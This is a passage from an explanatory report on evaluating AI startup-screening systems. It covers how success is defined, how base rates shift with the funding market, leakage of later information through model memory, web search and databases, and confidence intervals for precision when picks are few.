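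Evaluators can avoid this by counting only what happens within a fixed time after the decision date, but choosing the length is difficult. *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025) counts a startup as successful if it raises more money within one year of its seed round. This gives every company the same amount of time, but one year is probably too short. Carta's *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation* reports that 12.9% of startups with seed rounds in the third quarter of 2024 reached Series A within a year, the best figure in three years. Of those with seed rounds in the first quarter of 2021, 32.7% did so within two years. A one-year window would label many companies failures when they were only a few months from their next round.

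PHBench's window is 548 days, or about 18 months. Ihlamur and colleagues justify it partly by noting that it is about twice the 265-day median wait between launch and Series A. But they calculated that median only from rounds inside the window, so we can't tell from it how many companies raised a Series A later. The window was also still open for the most recent launches when they collected the funding data in April 2026. They estimate that fewer than 35 launches from 2025 will turn from failures into successes. Another 35 successes would add nearly 7% to the 528 in the dataset, though 35 is a tiny share of the 67,292 launches.

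Another option is to leave out companies whose outcome is unclear. Qu (2026), in *From Ideas to Actions*, tested a system that judges business ideas, using 37,569 companies in or near the AI industry. Success meant a listing, an acquisition, or a Series B or later round. Failure meant closing, or going without Series A-level funding for at least five years after both the founding and the last funding round. Qu excluded the 53% of companies that met neither definition, which raised the share of successes from 4.1% to 8.7%. Qu then chose a test sample in which 24.2% were successes.

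Under this rule, a company can count as a success at any age but as stagnant only after five years. The test can therefore include successful three-year-old companies but not stagnant ones of the same age. This probably makes the success rate among young companies in the test unusually high, and a model could learn to favour companies for their age alone. Applying the same minimum age to successes and failures would fix this.

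### The base rate moves with the funding market

Even when all companies are followed for the same length of time, the success rate depends on the year, because investors fund startups much more readily in some years than in others. The rates in PHBench's training and validation data show this.

| Launch year | Launches | Series A within 18 months | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6,122 | 48 | 0.78% |
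| 2020 | 7,264 | 94 | 1.29% |
| 2021 | 10,097 | 108 | 1.07% |
| 2022 | 8,448 | 42 | 0.50% |
| 2023 | 11,991 | 66 | 0.55% |
| 2024 | 5,826 | 40 | 0.69% |

A launch in 2020 was 2.6 times as likely to lead to a Series A as a launch in 2022. Ihlamur and colleagues attribute the difference to the funding boom of 2020 and 2021 and the contraction that followed.

Carta's records show similar swings. Carta's *Series A to Series B Is the Hardest Startup Leap* reports that 40% of startups that raised a Series A in 2020 reached Series B within two years, compared with 10–12% of those that raised one in 2022. Startups are unlikely to have become three or four times worse in two years. Carta's *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* puts the two-year rate from seed to Series A at 32.6% for the last quarter of 2019, and no quarter since the third of 2021 has reached 30%.

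These comparisons hold the waiting time fixed. Otherwise, a difference in rates could reflect the market, the waiting time or both. Carta's *Only 24 Percent of 2022 Seed Startups Have Reached Series A* shows that 51% of startups with seed rounds in 2020 reached Series A, but those companies had two more years to do so than the 2022 startups, as well as a better market.

A system that picked every 2020 launch in PHBench would have a lift of 1.6 over the 2019–2024 average without assessing any of the products. Evaluators should so compare picks with the base rate for their own year, or rank companies only against others from the same year. A fund shouldn't expect precision measured in a boom year to hold in a weak market.

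### How 3,441 companies became 259

The base rate also depends on which companies stay in the dataset. Bae and colleagues began with 3,441 companies from five funds' watchlists and kept 259 (7.5%).

| Companies remaining after each step | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Export from the watchlists | 3,441 | Unknown |
| Without duplicates and missed deals | 3,404 | Unknown |
| Without Series A investments | 3,401 | Unknown |
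| With a match in the 2025 funding records | 2,192 | 21.6% |
| With a known date for the first round | 1,715 | 23.4% |
| On a watchlist before the announcement of that round | 587 | 18.7% |
| With a first round before 28 February 2023 | 462 | 22.0% |
| With a match in a January 2022 database snapshot | 259 | 25.1% |

These figures also give rough success rates for the excluded companies. The largest cut with known outcomes removed 1,128 companies that the funds had listed only after the first round was public, and about 26% of them succeeded. Bae and colleagues were right to drop them, because the funds could no longer have joined those rounds. The next cut removed 125 companies with later first rounds. Only about 6% of these had succeeded, most likely because they had had the least time to succeed.

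The last step removed 203 companies that weren't in the 2022 snapshot. About 18% of them succeeded, compared with 25% of those that stayed, so requiring complete records raised the base rate. Companies may get into a database early because they are already attracting attention, or the companies in the snapshot may have started sooner.

All 259 companies also raised a first round. A fund going through its watchlist in 2021 couldn't have known which companies would do that, so later information influenced the choice of test cases, even if none of it reached the model. As a result, 25% is probably too high a base rate for a fund's full watchlist.

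### Missing records

Bae and colleagues dropped the 1,209 companies they couldn't match to funding records. If they had counted them all as failures, the success rate at that step would have been about 14% instead of 21.6%.

Ihlamur and colleagues counted missing companies as failures. They matched launches by web address to Crunchbase, an online database of companies and their funding, and found a match for only 8,275 of the 67,292. The success rate is 6.4% among the matched launches and 0.78% across the whole dataset. The true rate for all the launches is probably between the two, because some of the unmatched products surely never sought investment, while others belong to companies whose funding Crunchbase missed. Both rates count launches, so a company that launched three products appears three times.

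Counting companies missing from a database as failures can make a score look better than it is. Crunchbase covers American companies with institutional investors more completely than others. A model that favours these companies would seem to predict success when it partly predicts which companies are in the database. Excluding the missing companies avoids that error but leaves out the obscure applicants that a fund also has to judge.

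Chen and colleagues removed some founders from VCBench for a different reason: AI models had identified them at least twice from their anonymised profiles. This makes it harder for a model to score well by recognising founders, but it probably also removes some of the best-known successes.

### Applicants the fund turned down

The fund had invested in all 243 companies in the DealsFlow data. Rejected applicants have no recorded outcome, so the test shows only how well the scores rank companies that the fund's committee had already approved. It can't measure the system's recall, which is the share of good companies among all applicants that the system would have accepted. Scores usually predict less well within a preselected group, so these would probably do better across all applicants, but these data can't confirm it.

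Whether a fund can find outcomes for the companies it rejected depends on the label it uses. A fund has return multiples only for companies whose shares it bought, but a Series A is usually public, so the fund can look up which rejected applicants went on to raise one. DIALECTIC's test works this way, and the five funds had invested in only 6 of its 259 companies. The funding label is a poorer measure of returns, but it lets a fund test the decision that screening involves.

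Such a comparison is still imperfect because a fund's money and advice may help a company reach its Series A. Bae and colleagues note that a backtest can't show how the company would have done without that support. If a rejected applicant failed, the rejection may have been part of the reason.

### Choices to fix before scoring

Evaluators should write down their definitions of success before anyone sees a score, because otherwise they can pick whichever definition makes the system look best. DealsFlow's scores have an AUC of 0.71 for write-offs and 0.79 for investments worth more than twice their cost. Tang and Carson report both figures, but a less careful team could have published only the higher one.

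A fund that collects outcomes on 1 December 2026 to test a ranking of seed applications might choose the following:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | A Series A of any size, plus return multiples for companies in the fund's own portfolio |
| Horizon | 36 months from the decision date |
| Minimum age | 39 months for successes and failures alike, so no decisions after 1 September 2023 |
| Missing records | Failures in the main result, then a second calculation without them |

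The extra three months allow for late announcements, since Ihlamur and colleagues say that rounds are usually announced one to three months after they close. The return multiples would take longer to assess than the Series A label, probably five years or more judging by the DealsFlow portfolio. If the two treatments of missing records lead to different conclusions, the fund should look up the missing companies by hand, starting with those the system scored highest.

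## Keeping later information out of the backtest

Evaluators need information from after the decision date to label companies as successes or failures, but none of it may reach the system they are testing. If it does, the backtest has *look-ahead bias*, and the scores look more accurate than they would have been on the decision date. Later information can enter through the model's training data, live web searches, databases that show a company's current status, and features collected long after the decision.

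When successes are few, even a small leak can ruin a test. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies with 20 successes, a system that picks 50 companies at random would find one success on average. Suppose instead that the system's language model memorised the outcomes of four of the successes during training, so the system always picks those four and chooses the other 46 at random. It would find 4.7 successes on average, a precision of about 9.5% and a lift of 4.7. That is almost as good as the system in the example, although the model memorised only 0.4% of the outcomes and can't predict the rest.

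### Outcomes memorised in training

A language model learns from text written before a date called its *knowledge cutoff*. If that text includes articles about a startup's later funding, the model may rate the startup highly because of them, even when the prompt contains only facts from before that funding, and its answer may not reveal this.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. For some past dates, it gave the exact level of the S&P 500 share index. It also recalled individual share prices, and was more accurate for prominent companies and recent periods.

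Telling the model to ignore what happened later, the simplest remedy, doesn't work. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and to forecast whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for quarters between 2010 and its real training cutoff, and only 40% for quarters after that cutoff. The 40% figure can cover only a few quarters, but the near-equal accuracy before and after 2010 is enough to show that the instruction had no effect.

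Lower accuracy after such an instruction wouldn't have proved much either, because a model that remembers the outcome can still imitate a worse forecaster. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove more generally that when a model has seen the outcomes, we can't tell from its forecasts alone how much of their accuracy comes from skill. If a prompt fails to draw out a memory, the model may still have one that a different prompt would reveal.

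### Measuring what a model has memorised

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure memory separately from the forecast. They describe a contaminated forecast like this:

forecast = honest forecast + γ × L × surprise

The honest forecast is the best forecast possible from the information available at the time, and the surprise is the part of the outcome that this information couldn't predict. L and γ both run from 0 to 1. L measures how fully the model has memorised that particular outcome, and γ measures how much the model's memories affect its forecasts. If either is zero, no later information leaks into the forecast.

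To measure L, Gao and his co-authors give the model a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. L is the total probability that the model assigns to "up" and "down". On 29 July 2020, news of a government loan sent Kodak's shares up by as much as 318%. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of 99.99% to "up" for that day without being given any news.

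The model's cutoff is December 2023. For dates between 2012 and 2023, about 23% of the share-price questions had an L of 0.95 or more. For 2024, none of the 7,806 questions had an L above 0.0001.

The next step is to check whether the memories affect forecasts. The model read news headlines and forecast the next day's share price. An increase of one standard deviation in L strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. When the model used companies' earnings calls to forecast their investment spending, the same increase in L strengthened the link between forecast and actual spending by 12%.

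Well-covered companies might also be easier to forecast for other reasons. Gao and his co-authors point out that the effect disappeared after the cutoff, but L was close to zero for every company by then, so the test was unlikely to detect an effect. Their more convincing evidence is that the model's answers to the questions without any headline predicted returns when L was high.

A venture fund can adapt the method by giving the model each company's name and asking whether the company raised a Series A by a certain date, with "unknown" as an option. If the provider doesn't reveal the probability of each answer, the fund can ask 20 times and count the answers. The fund can then recalculate its results without the companies for which the model confidently gave an outcome, right or wrong.

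Most startups are probably too obscure for the model to have memorised much about them. Even for listed companies, only 2.1% of questions about investment spending had an L above 0.5. But the press covers funding rounds and large sales more than quiet failures, so the few outcomes the model has memorised are likely to be mostly successes.

### DIALECTIC shares its baseline's exposure

Bae and colleagues warn that the model's memory may inflate the results of their yes-or-no baseline. They don't give the same warning about DIALECTIC, although it runs on the same model, GPT-5 mini, and its inputs include the company's name, web address and team members' names. Both also use the same collected facts, so anything the model added from memory while collecting them would reach both.

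The size of the effect might still differ between the baseline and DIALECTIC. The baseline asks a yes-or-no question, which lets the model act directly on a memory. DIALECTIC has to argue both sides, which may dilute the memory's effect, but it also calls the model many more times per company, and each call is another chance for a memory to affect the score. Without measuring this, a fund shouldn't assume that the baseline would do worse than DIALECTIC if neither could draw on memory.

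Bae and colleagues don't give the model's knowledge cutoff, but OpenAI lists it as 31 May 2024. All 259 companies had announced their first rounds at least 15 months before then, so the training data could include many of their Series A rounds. Only the rounds announced between June 2024 and September 2025 came after the cutoff.

A simple test is to check whether DIALECTIC ranks companies that raised a Series A before the model's training cutoff above those that raised one after it. Companies that raise money sooner may just be stronger, so a higher ranking wouldn't prove that the model used memorised outcomes. Running the same comparison on a model with an earlier cutoff would help to separate the two explanations.

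DIALECTIC ranked the companies held back for the final test no better than chance, so any later information its language model had memorised can't have helped much there. The risk of such leakage would matter more if the same set-up produced a good result.

### Hiding the names

Removing names makes it harder for a model to connect a company with its outcome, but the remaining details can still identify the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen with all names, numbers, places and dates removed. The model still identified the company and the quarter, and it identified the company in every anonymised call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Startups are much less famous, but their founders' careers can be just as distinctive.

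Early in their work on VCBench, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a founder's job history that described employers instead of naming them, for example as a consumer genomics company worth over $3 billion. With web search, the model identified the founder in under two minutes. The final VCBench profiles therefore leave out names, places and dates, sort companies into 61 broad industries and give the length of each job as a range.

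Chen and colleagues tested the profiles of 300 successful founders by telling Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to identify the founders. Only Gemini-2.5-Pro could search the web.

| Profile format | Identified with web search | Identified without |
|---|---|---|
| Only the founder's name hidden | 77.0% | 17.2% |
| Names of institutions also removed | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| Final VCBench format | 15.1% | 1.3% |

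The final format protects well against a model working from memory alone, but a system with web search could still identify about one in seven successful founders. The models tested date from 2025, so anyone using a newer model should repeat the test.

Part of the protection is also accidental. The profiles replace each university's name with its position in a world ranking. This made founders harder to identify, because the models often looked up the position in the current ranking and got the wrong university. Chen and colleagues had expected it to make founders easier to identify. A model that used the ranking for the right year might identify more of them.

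### Why anonymised profiles get lower scores

Chen and colleagues also asked two models to predict success from profiles that hid only the founder's name. Both did better with these profiles than with the final format. The numbers of picks below are estimates from average precision and recall, assuming each model judged all 9,000 founders.

| Model and format | Precision | Recall | Correct picks | Wrong picks |
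|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, only name hidden | 45.8% | 20.0% | 162 | 192 |
| GPT-4o, final format | 29.1% | 16.2% | 131 | 320 |
| o3, only name hidden | 51.7% | 20.6% | 167 | 156 |
| o3, final format | 42.4% | 7.0% | 57 | 77 |

Chen and colleagues suspect that memory explains more of the gap than lost information does, because the gap is so large. But anonymisation removes useful information along with clues to a founder's identity. The name of a former employer can help a model recognise a founder, but an investor would also want to know whether someone had worked at Google or at an unknown agency. The final format also adds some information, since it includes founders' earlier company sales and listings and the less anonymised one doesn't.

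The estimates suggest that the explanation may differ between the two models. With more detail, o3 found about 110 more successes, as expected if it recognised successful founders. GPT-4o found only about 31 more, and its precision rose mainly because it made about 128 fewer wrong picks. Small experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that models identify unsuccessful founders only about a third as often as successful ones. GPT-4o therefore probably didn't recognise most of the founders it stopped picking, and the extra detail may have helped it reject them. It may also have rejected founders because their employers were unfamiliar, which would be a subtler effect of memory.

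Company names can also make forecasts worse. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model forecast share prices better from anonymised headlines than from the originals, apparently because its general knowledge of the companies interfered. A small difference in accuracy between named and anonymised inputs could therefore hide a gain from memory offset by a similar loss from this interference.

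One way to separate the effect of memory from that of information is to train an ordinary statistical model on both formats. That model's only data on founders is its training examples, so any gain from the fuller profiles on new founders must come from the information in them. Another way is to replace each employer and university with a similar one, which keeps most of the information but removes the link to a real person. If a language model's advantage disappears after the swap, the advantage probably came from recognising founders.

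### Testing on companies from after the cutoff

The more reliable remedy is to use a model whose training ended before the decision dates. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, also recommends managing this leak through the choice of model and research design. In *Beyond Isolated Investor*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5, which has a training cutoff of September 2021, to simulate groups of investors judging 2,507 startups that had raised their first money between September 2021 and November 2022. A startup counted as successful if it raised more money within a year, and 21% did.

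Among the ten startups the system ranked highest each month, 37.5% succeeded on average. With two newer models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the averages were 38.1% and 38.3%. Liu and colleagues think leaked information probably contributed to these gains, but differences of less than one percentage point could also come from chance or better models.

Startups take years to succeed or fail, so the model is old by the time this remedy produces results. A fund that wants 36 months of outcomes could use Llama-3.3-70B on companies it considered in January 2024, but it wouldn't have results until January 2027. DealsFlow's model, GPT-6 Luna, has a cutoff of 18 May 2026, so the same test would take until mid-2029. A good result with an old model also doesn't show that a newer one would do as well.

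Researchers have begun to train models only on text from before a chosen date, which would allow tests on older companies. Gao and colleagues mention one with 4 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in the Llama model they used. Forward tests avoid the problem entirely because the system scores companies before anyone knows the outcome. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes live forecasting benchmarks that work this way.

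Testing a few recent companies isn't enough to show that a backtest of mostly older ones is free of later information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that, in a small sample from after the model's training cutoff, real skill and undetected memory can produce statistically indistinguishable results. In venture data, even a few hundred recent companies may include only a handful of successes.

### Live web search

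Even a model with no memory of a company can find its outcome online. An investor searching in 2021 would have found a startup's website and perhaps a short article, while the same search today may return news of a sale or a bankruptcy.

To limit this leak, Bae and colleagues filtered DIALECTIC's search results by date and used the last copy of each startup's homepage that the Internet Archive had saved before the company announced its first funding round. They also told the model to search for information about the industry instead of particular companies.

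The archived page is the stronger protection because the archive records when it saved each copy. A search filter depends on the date the search engine assigns to a page, and publishers can edit a page later without changing its date. The order of the results can also leak information, since an old article about a company that later became famous may rank higher than an equally old one about a company that failed. Bae and colleagues don't report testing the filter. A fund could test it by searching for known later events, such as a company's Series A, and counting the filtered results that mention them.

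DealsFlow's searches had no date limit, so Tang and Carson tried to measure how much later information may have leaked into its ratings. For each of the 142 investments at least three years old, they recorded whether the model had found outside evidence for its ratings in the four categories where such evidence could confirm them.

| Outcome | Investments | Categories with outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
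| Worth more than twice cost | 22 | 63.6% |
| Worth up to twice cost | 31 | 43.5% |
| Valued at cost | 27 | 46.3% |
| Other losses | 19 | 46.1% |
| Written off | 43 | 37.8% |

The differences between the groups are statistically significant (p = 0.031). Hindsight would produce this pattern, because successful companies attract press coverage and failed ones take down their websites. Real early progress would also produce it, since a startup that already had well-known customers would have been easier to check at the time and more likely to succeed later. Tang and Carson acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

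They also built a baseline that scores a company only by the share of the four categories with outside evidence. Its rank correlation with investment returns was 0.22, compared with 0.45 for the full DealsFlow system. The difference was 0.235 (95% interval 0.037 to 0.429), so the amount of evidence alone probably doesn't explain how well DealsFlow ranked the investments. On the two AUC measures, for write-offs and for investments worth more than twice their cost, DealsFlow's lead over the baseline was too small to rule out chance.

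The baseline can't rule out a leak through the content of the evidence. It counts an article about a large new customer the same as one about a product launch, but the first could raise the model's ratings much more. If that article appeared after the investment, later information would improve the full system's results, and the baseline would not reveal it. The baseline also depends on the model's judgement of whether evidence supports a category. In a separate check of 20 new applications, reviewers could not confirm 6 of the 48 categories that the model had marked as supported.

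The fund could use DealsFlow's stored source lists to manually date the sources for the 22 most successful investments and the 43 write-offs. It could then score those companies again using only pages that existed before each decision. If the scores' correlation with returns fell sharply, hindsight would be a likely explanation, though it could also have fallen because the archives might be missing some useful early evidence.

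Tang and Carson also assess their test against Kong and colleagues' 2026 checklist for language models in finance. The checklist treats memory and retrieval as separate risks, and DealsFlow's backtest controls neither. The other items on the checklist are whether the test includes companies that failed, whether the model's stated reasons hold up, whether its confidence is justified, and what the system costs to run.

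### Databases that show the present

A database can leak the outcome even if the system never searches the web. DealsFlow's extract from Companies House, the British company register, gives each company's current status, directors and charges (debts secured on its assets). If a company has since closed, the extract may describe it as dissolved, which no investor could have read at the time. The fund could test for this leak by removing the extract and scoring the companies again. The best remedy is to rebuild the extract from documents filed before the decision date.

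Another remedy is to use an old copy of the database. Bae and colleagues took company descriptions, industries and team details from a Crunchbase copy dated 24 January 2022, not from the 2025 records they used to label successes. But a single old copy can't match every decision date. For a company that announced its first round in January 2021, the details could include information from up to a year after the round. For one that announced in February 2023, they were a year out of date, which puts the system at a disadvantage compared with an investor at the time.

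Bae and colleagues think the newer details reveal little about the future, because they rarely change and don't mention later funding. This is probably right for a company's industry. A team list is riskier, since it may include people the company could hire only after it raised money. Bae and colleagues could check by comparing DIALECTIC's results for companies that announced their rounds before and after 24 January 2022, because only the first group could have benefited.

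### Features collected late

Some numbers keep changing after the event they are supposed to describe. PHBench is meant to predict a Series A from what people could see when a product launched, but Ihlamur and colleagues collected the makers' follower counts in 2026. The median was 360 followers for launches that led to a Series A and 54 for the rest. A company that raises millions attracts followers, so the count partly reflects the outcome, though some of the difference may have existed at launch.

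When Ihlamur and colleagues removed follower counts from one of their models, its average precision fell from 0.113 to 0.105. That part of the data had only 53 successes, so a drop this small could easily be chance. The drop also doesn't measure the leak of later information, because removing the counts takes away any legitimate information they held, and related features such as the number of makers may partly replace them.

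A better test would compare how much follower counts improve predictions for old and recent launches. Makers of 2019 products had about seven years to gain followers before the data collection, while those who launched in 2025 had months. If the counts help much more for old launches, followers gained after launch are a likely reason. The high success rates of 2020 and 2021 complicate this comparison, so each group should include several launch years.

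Ihlamur and colleagues included the same follower counts in the prompts for the three language models they tested, but rounded them to the nearest thousand. The medians of 360 and 54 both round to zero, so the leak could affect only launches whose makers had at least 500 followers combined.

Votes, comments and reviews may have the same problem as follower counts. Ihlamur and colleagues describe them as launch-day data, but seem to have collected these totals years later too. Reviews are the greatest concern, because customers can write them long after a launch, and the number of reviews was the fourth most important feature in one of the main models. Removing follower counts wouldn't reveal a leak through these other totals.

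Evaluators can take the original numbers from an archived copy of the launch page, if one exists. Otherwise they should leave the feature out. A fund can avoid the problem in future tests by saving every number with the date it was recorded and never overwriting old values.

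## Estimating precision from a handful of successes

Even a backtest with no leaks and a sensible definition of success gives only an estimate of precision, and the reliability of that estimate depends on the number of picks. If a system picks 20 of PHBench's 67,292 launches, its precision is calculated from 20 outcomes. The other launches help to establish the base rate, but they don't make the precision estimate more reliable.

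A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the same method picked a very large number of batches of companies under the same conditions, the share of all picks that succeeded would be its true precision. If we calculated an interval from each batch, about 95% of the intervals should contain that value. The share that actually do is called the *coverage*. This applies to a threshold that the evaluators fixed in advance. If they try many thresholds and report the best one, the interval will be too high.

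### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval works well for small numbers of picks. If x of n picks succeed, its two ends are:

(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

z sets the confidence level, and is 1.96 for 95% because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. This makes z²/2 equal to 1.92, so the centre of the interval is the precision we would get after adding 1.92 successes and 1.92 failures. The addition pulls the estimate towards 50%, noticeably with 6 picks and hardly at all with 600. Under the square root, x(n − x)/n estimates how much the number of successes would vary from batch to batch, and z²/4 keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when every pick fails or every pick succeeds.

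Bae and colleagues report that the human investors in DIALECTIC's data, from five funds, invested in 6 of the 259 companies and that 2 of the 6 succeeded, a precision of 33%. With x = 2 and n = 6, the formula gives an interval of (3.92 ± 2.97) / 9.84, or about 10% to 70%.

### Why the simple normal interval fails

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed precision and n is the number of picks. For 2 successes in 6 picks it gives −4% to 71%. For no successes in 10 picks it gives 0% to 0%, although ten failures don't prove that success is impossible.

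The formula goes wrong because it estimates the spread from the observed precision, which may be far from the true precision when there are few picks. Wilson's method instead calculates the spread for each possible true precision and keeps the precision values that fit the observed result.

More picks don't reliably solve the problem when successes are rare. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates the coverage of the normal 95% interval for a true rate of 0.5%, slightly below PHBench's base rate. Coverage is 94.5% with 591 cases but drops to 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one success, which make up about 15% of the total. The upper end of their interval is about 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.5% when n reaches 592, so all of these intervals then miss the true rate.

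*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that, in simulated tests of language models, 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the observed results, also did badly. If all ten observed results are failures, every new sample will contain only failures too, so the bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty.

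Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, likewise advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 cases and recommends Wilson intervals for yes-or-no outcomes. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, a limit loosely based on simulations, so it would give none for the six human investments.

### When to use the exact interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the true precision at which the observed number of successes or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the true precision at which that number or fewer would have the same probability. For 2 successes in 6 picks, the interval runs from 4% to 78%.

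The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never falls below 95% but is often well above it, so the interval is usually wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless the user requires guaranteed coverage of at least 95%. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the very similar Jeffreys interval.

The exact interval's guaranteed coverage can be worth having in venture data, because the Wilson interval's coverage can drop to about 84% when the expected number of successes is far below one. If someone picks 20 PHBench launches at random, there is a 15% chance that at least one succeeds. The Wilson interval for 1 success in 20 starts at 0.9%, which is above the base rate of 0.78%, so a lucky random choice would look like skill. The exact interval starts at 0.1%, which is below the base rate. Evaluators should therefore use the exact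 interval when they claim to beat a very low base rate with only one or two successes.

### Intervals for typical results

The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for precision.

| Successes | 10 picks | 50 picks | 200 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 1 | 1.8% to 40.4% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 2 | 5.7% to 51.0% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 23.7% to 76.3% | 4.3% to 21.4% | 1.1% to 5.7% |

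The hypothetical system that picked 50 of 1,000 companies and found 5 of the 20 successes had a precision of 10% and a lift of 5. Its precision could plausibly be anything from 4.3% to 21.4%. If the base rate is 2%, its lift is between 2.2 and 10.7. The system is very likely better than random selection, but we don't know whether it is twice as good or ten times as good. Recall, which is measured over the 20 successes instead of the 50 picks, is also uncertain, with an interval from 11% to 47%.

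When none of n picks succeeds, the *rule of three* gives a quick 95% upper confidence limit of 3/n for the true precision. If the true precision is p, the chance that all n picks fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The limit is 6% for 50 picks and 1.5% for 200. The limits in the table are slightly higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end. With 10 picks the rule gives 30%, compared with 26% from the full calculation, so it is best used for samples of more than about 30.

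A run of failures may be only weak evidence of low precision. Under the rule, if 50 picks from PHBench all failed, the system's true precision could still be nearly eight times the base rate. The upper limit wouldn't fall to the base rate until about 385 picks had failed in a row.

### What six investments can show

The base rate in DIALECTIC's data is 25%. Someone who picked six of the companies at random would have an 18% chance of no successes (0.75^6) and a 36% chance of exactly one (6 × 0.25 × 0.75^5). That leaves a 47% chance of two or more, which would match or beat the investors.

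At least four of the six investments would have had to succeed to make random selection an unlikely explanation. Random picks would produce four or more successes about 4% of the time, and three or more 17% of the time. Even an investor with a true success rate of 50%, twice the base rate, would get four or more successes in six only about a third of the time.

The comparison with DIALECTIC uses even less data, because Bae and colleagues used half the companies to choose settings and the other half for the final test, with three of the investments in each half. If each half contains one of the two successes, the interval for the investors' precision is 6% to 79%. If one half contains both, its interval is 21% to 94% and the other's is 0% to 56%. The investors' precision is also a weighted average over five funds, which made little more than one investment each on average, so it doesn't measure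 how well any particular fund chooses.

With so few picks, changing a single label can change the conclusion. This table shows the effect of relabelling one of the six companies from success to failure or the reverse.

| Successes in six | Precision | 95% interval | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3% to 56% | 0.7 |
| 2 (reported) | 33% | 10% to 70% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 19% to 81% | 2.0 |

Changing one label could make investors who seem to do slightly better than chance seem to do worse than chance, or twice as well. Such a change is plausible. For example, a company that closed its Series A in August 2025 but announced it in October would count as a failure, because the funding records date from 1 September.

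The 50-pick example is less fragile. Relabelling one picked company as a success would raise precision from 10% to 12% and lift from 5 to 5.7. If the company were unpicked, precision would stay the same, but the base rate would rise to 2.1% and lift would fall to 4.8. Evaluators can check every picked company's outcome by hand when there are only a few dozen, and should also report how much one wrong label would change the result.

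### What "matches the precision of human VCs" can mean

Bae and colleagues write in their abstract that DIALECTIC "matches the precision of human VCs". This is fair if it means that the system's observed precision at a high threshold was close to the investors'. They acknowledge that the human figure is based on only six companies. But many readers will take the claim to mean that DIALECTIC chooses startups as well as professional investors do, and the data can't support that.

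To support a claim of no difference, a test would have to show that any real difference is small, which is much harder than failing to find one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a test may find no significant difference either because any difference is too small to matter or because there are too few data to detect it. According to Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, about half of scientific papers wrongly treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

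A small sample makes this mistake easier. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) discuss projects that repeated earlier studies and counted a replication as successful when neither study found a significant effect. They point out that researchers can almost always achieve this if their samples are small enough. Likewise, almost any method could "match" three human investments, and GPT-5 mini's plain yes-or-no answers also did.

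Evaluators can use an *equivalence test* to check whether the system and the investors perform about equally well. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the system is better by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is worse by more than that. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the evaluators can call the system and the investors equivalent. Tomek and colleagues note that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at one end.

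Suppose DIALECTIC had also made six picks and two had succeeded. The observed difference would be zero, but the 90% interval for the true difference (calculated by combining the two Wilson intervals) would run from about −39 to +39 percentage points. Any fund would consider a 39-point difference important.

Testing the system on more companies wouldn't solve this. Even if we knew that its true precision was exactly 33%, the interval for the difference would still run from −32 to +22 points, because the 90% interval for the investors alone is 12% to 65%, and only more human decisions could narrow that.

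Venture screening has no standard margin. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of difference would change a decision. Drug regulators, for example, treat two medicines as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their measured effects on drug levels lies between 0.80 and 1.25. If human precision is 33%, the same ratios would set limits of 27% and 42% for the system's precision. A fund that mainly wants to save analysts' time may only need to know that the system isn't much worse, so one of the two tests is enough. Either way, the fund should choose the margin before it sees the results.

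Matching these investors wouldn't prove skill either. The interval for their precision includes the 25% base rate, so the system could match them and still be no better than random selection. The comparison also depends on whether the investors and the system faced the same choice.

### When companies succeed or fail together

All these intervals are valid only if each pick succeeds or fails independently of the others, and startups often don't. Startups from the same year depend on the same funding market, those in the same sector may lose customers to the same new product, and two companies with the same founder share that founder's strengths and weaknesses. PHBench counts launches rather than companies, so a single Series A can count as several successes.

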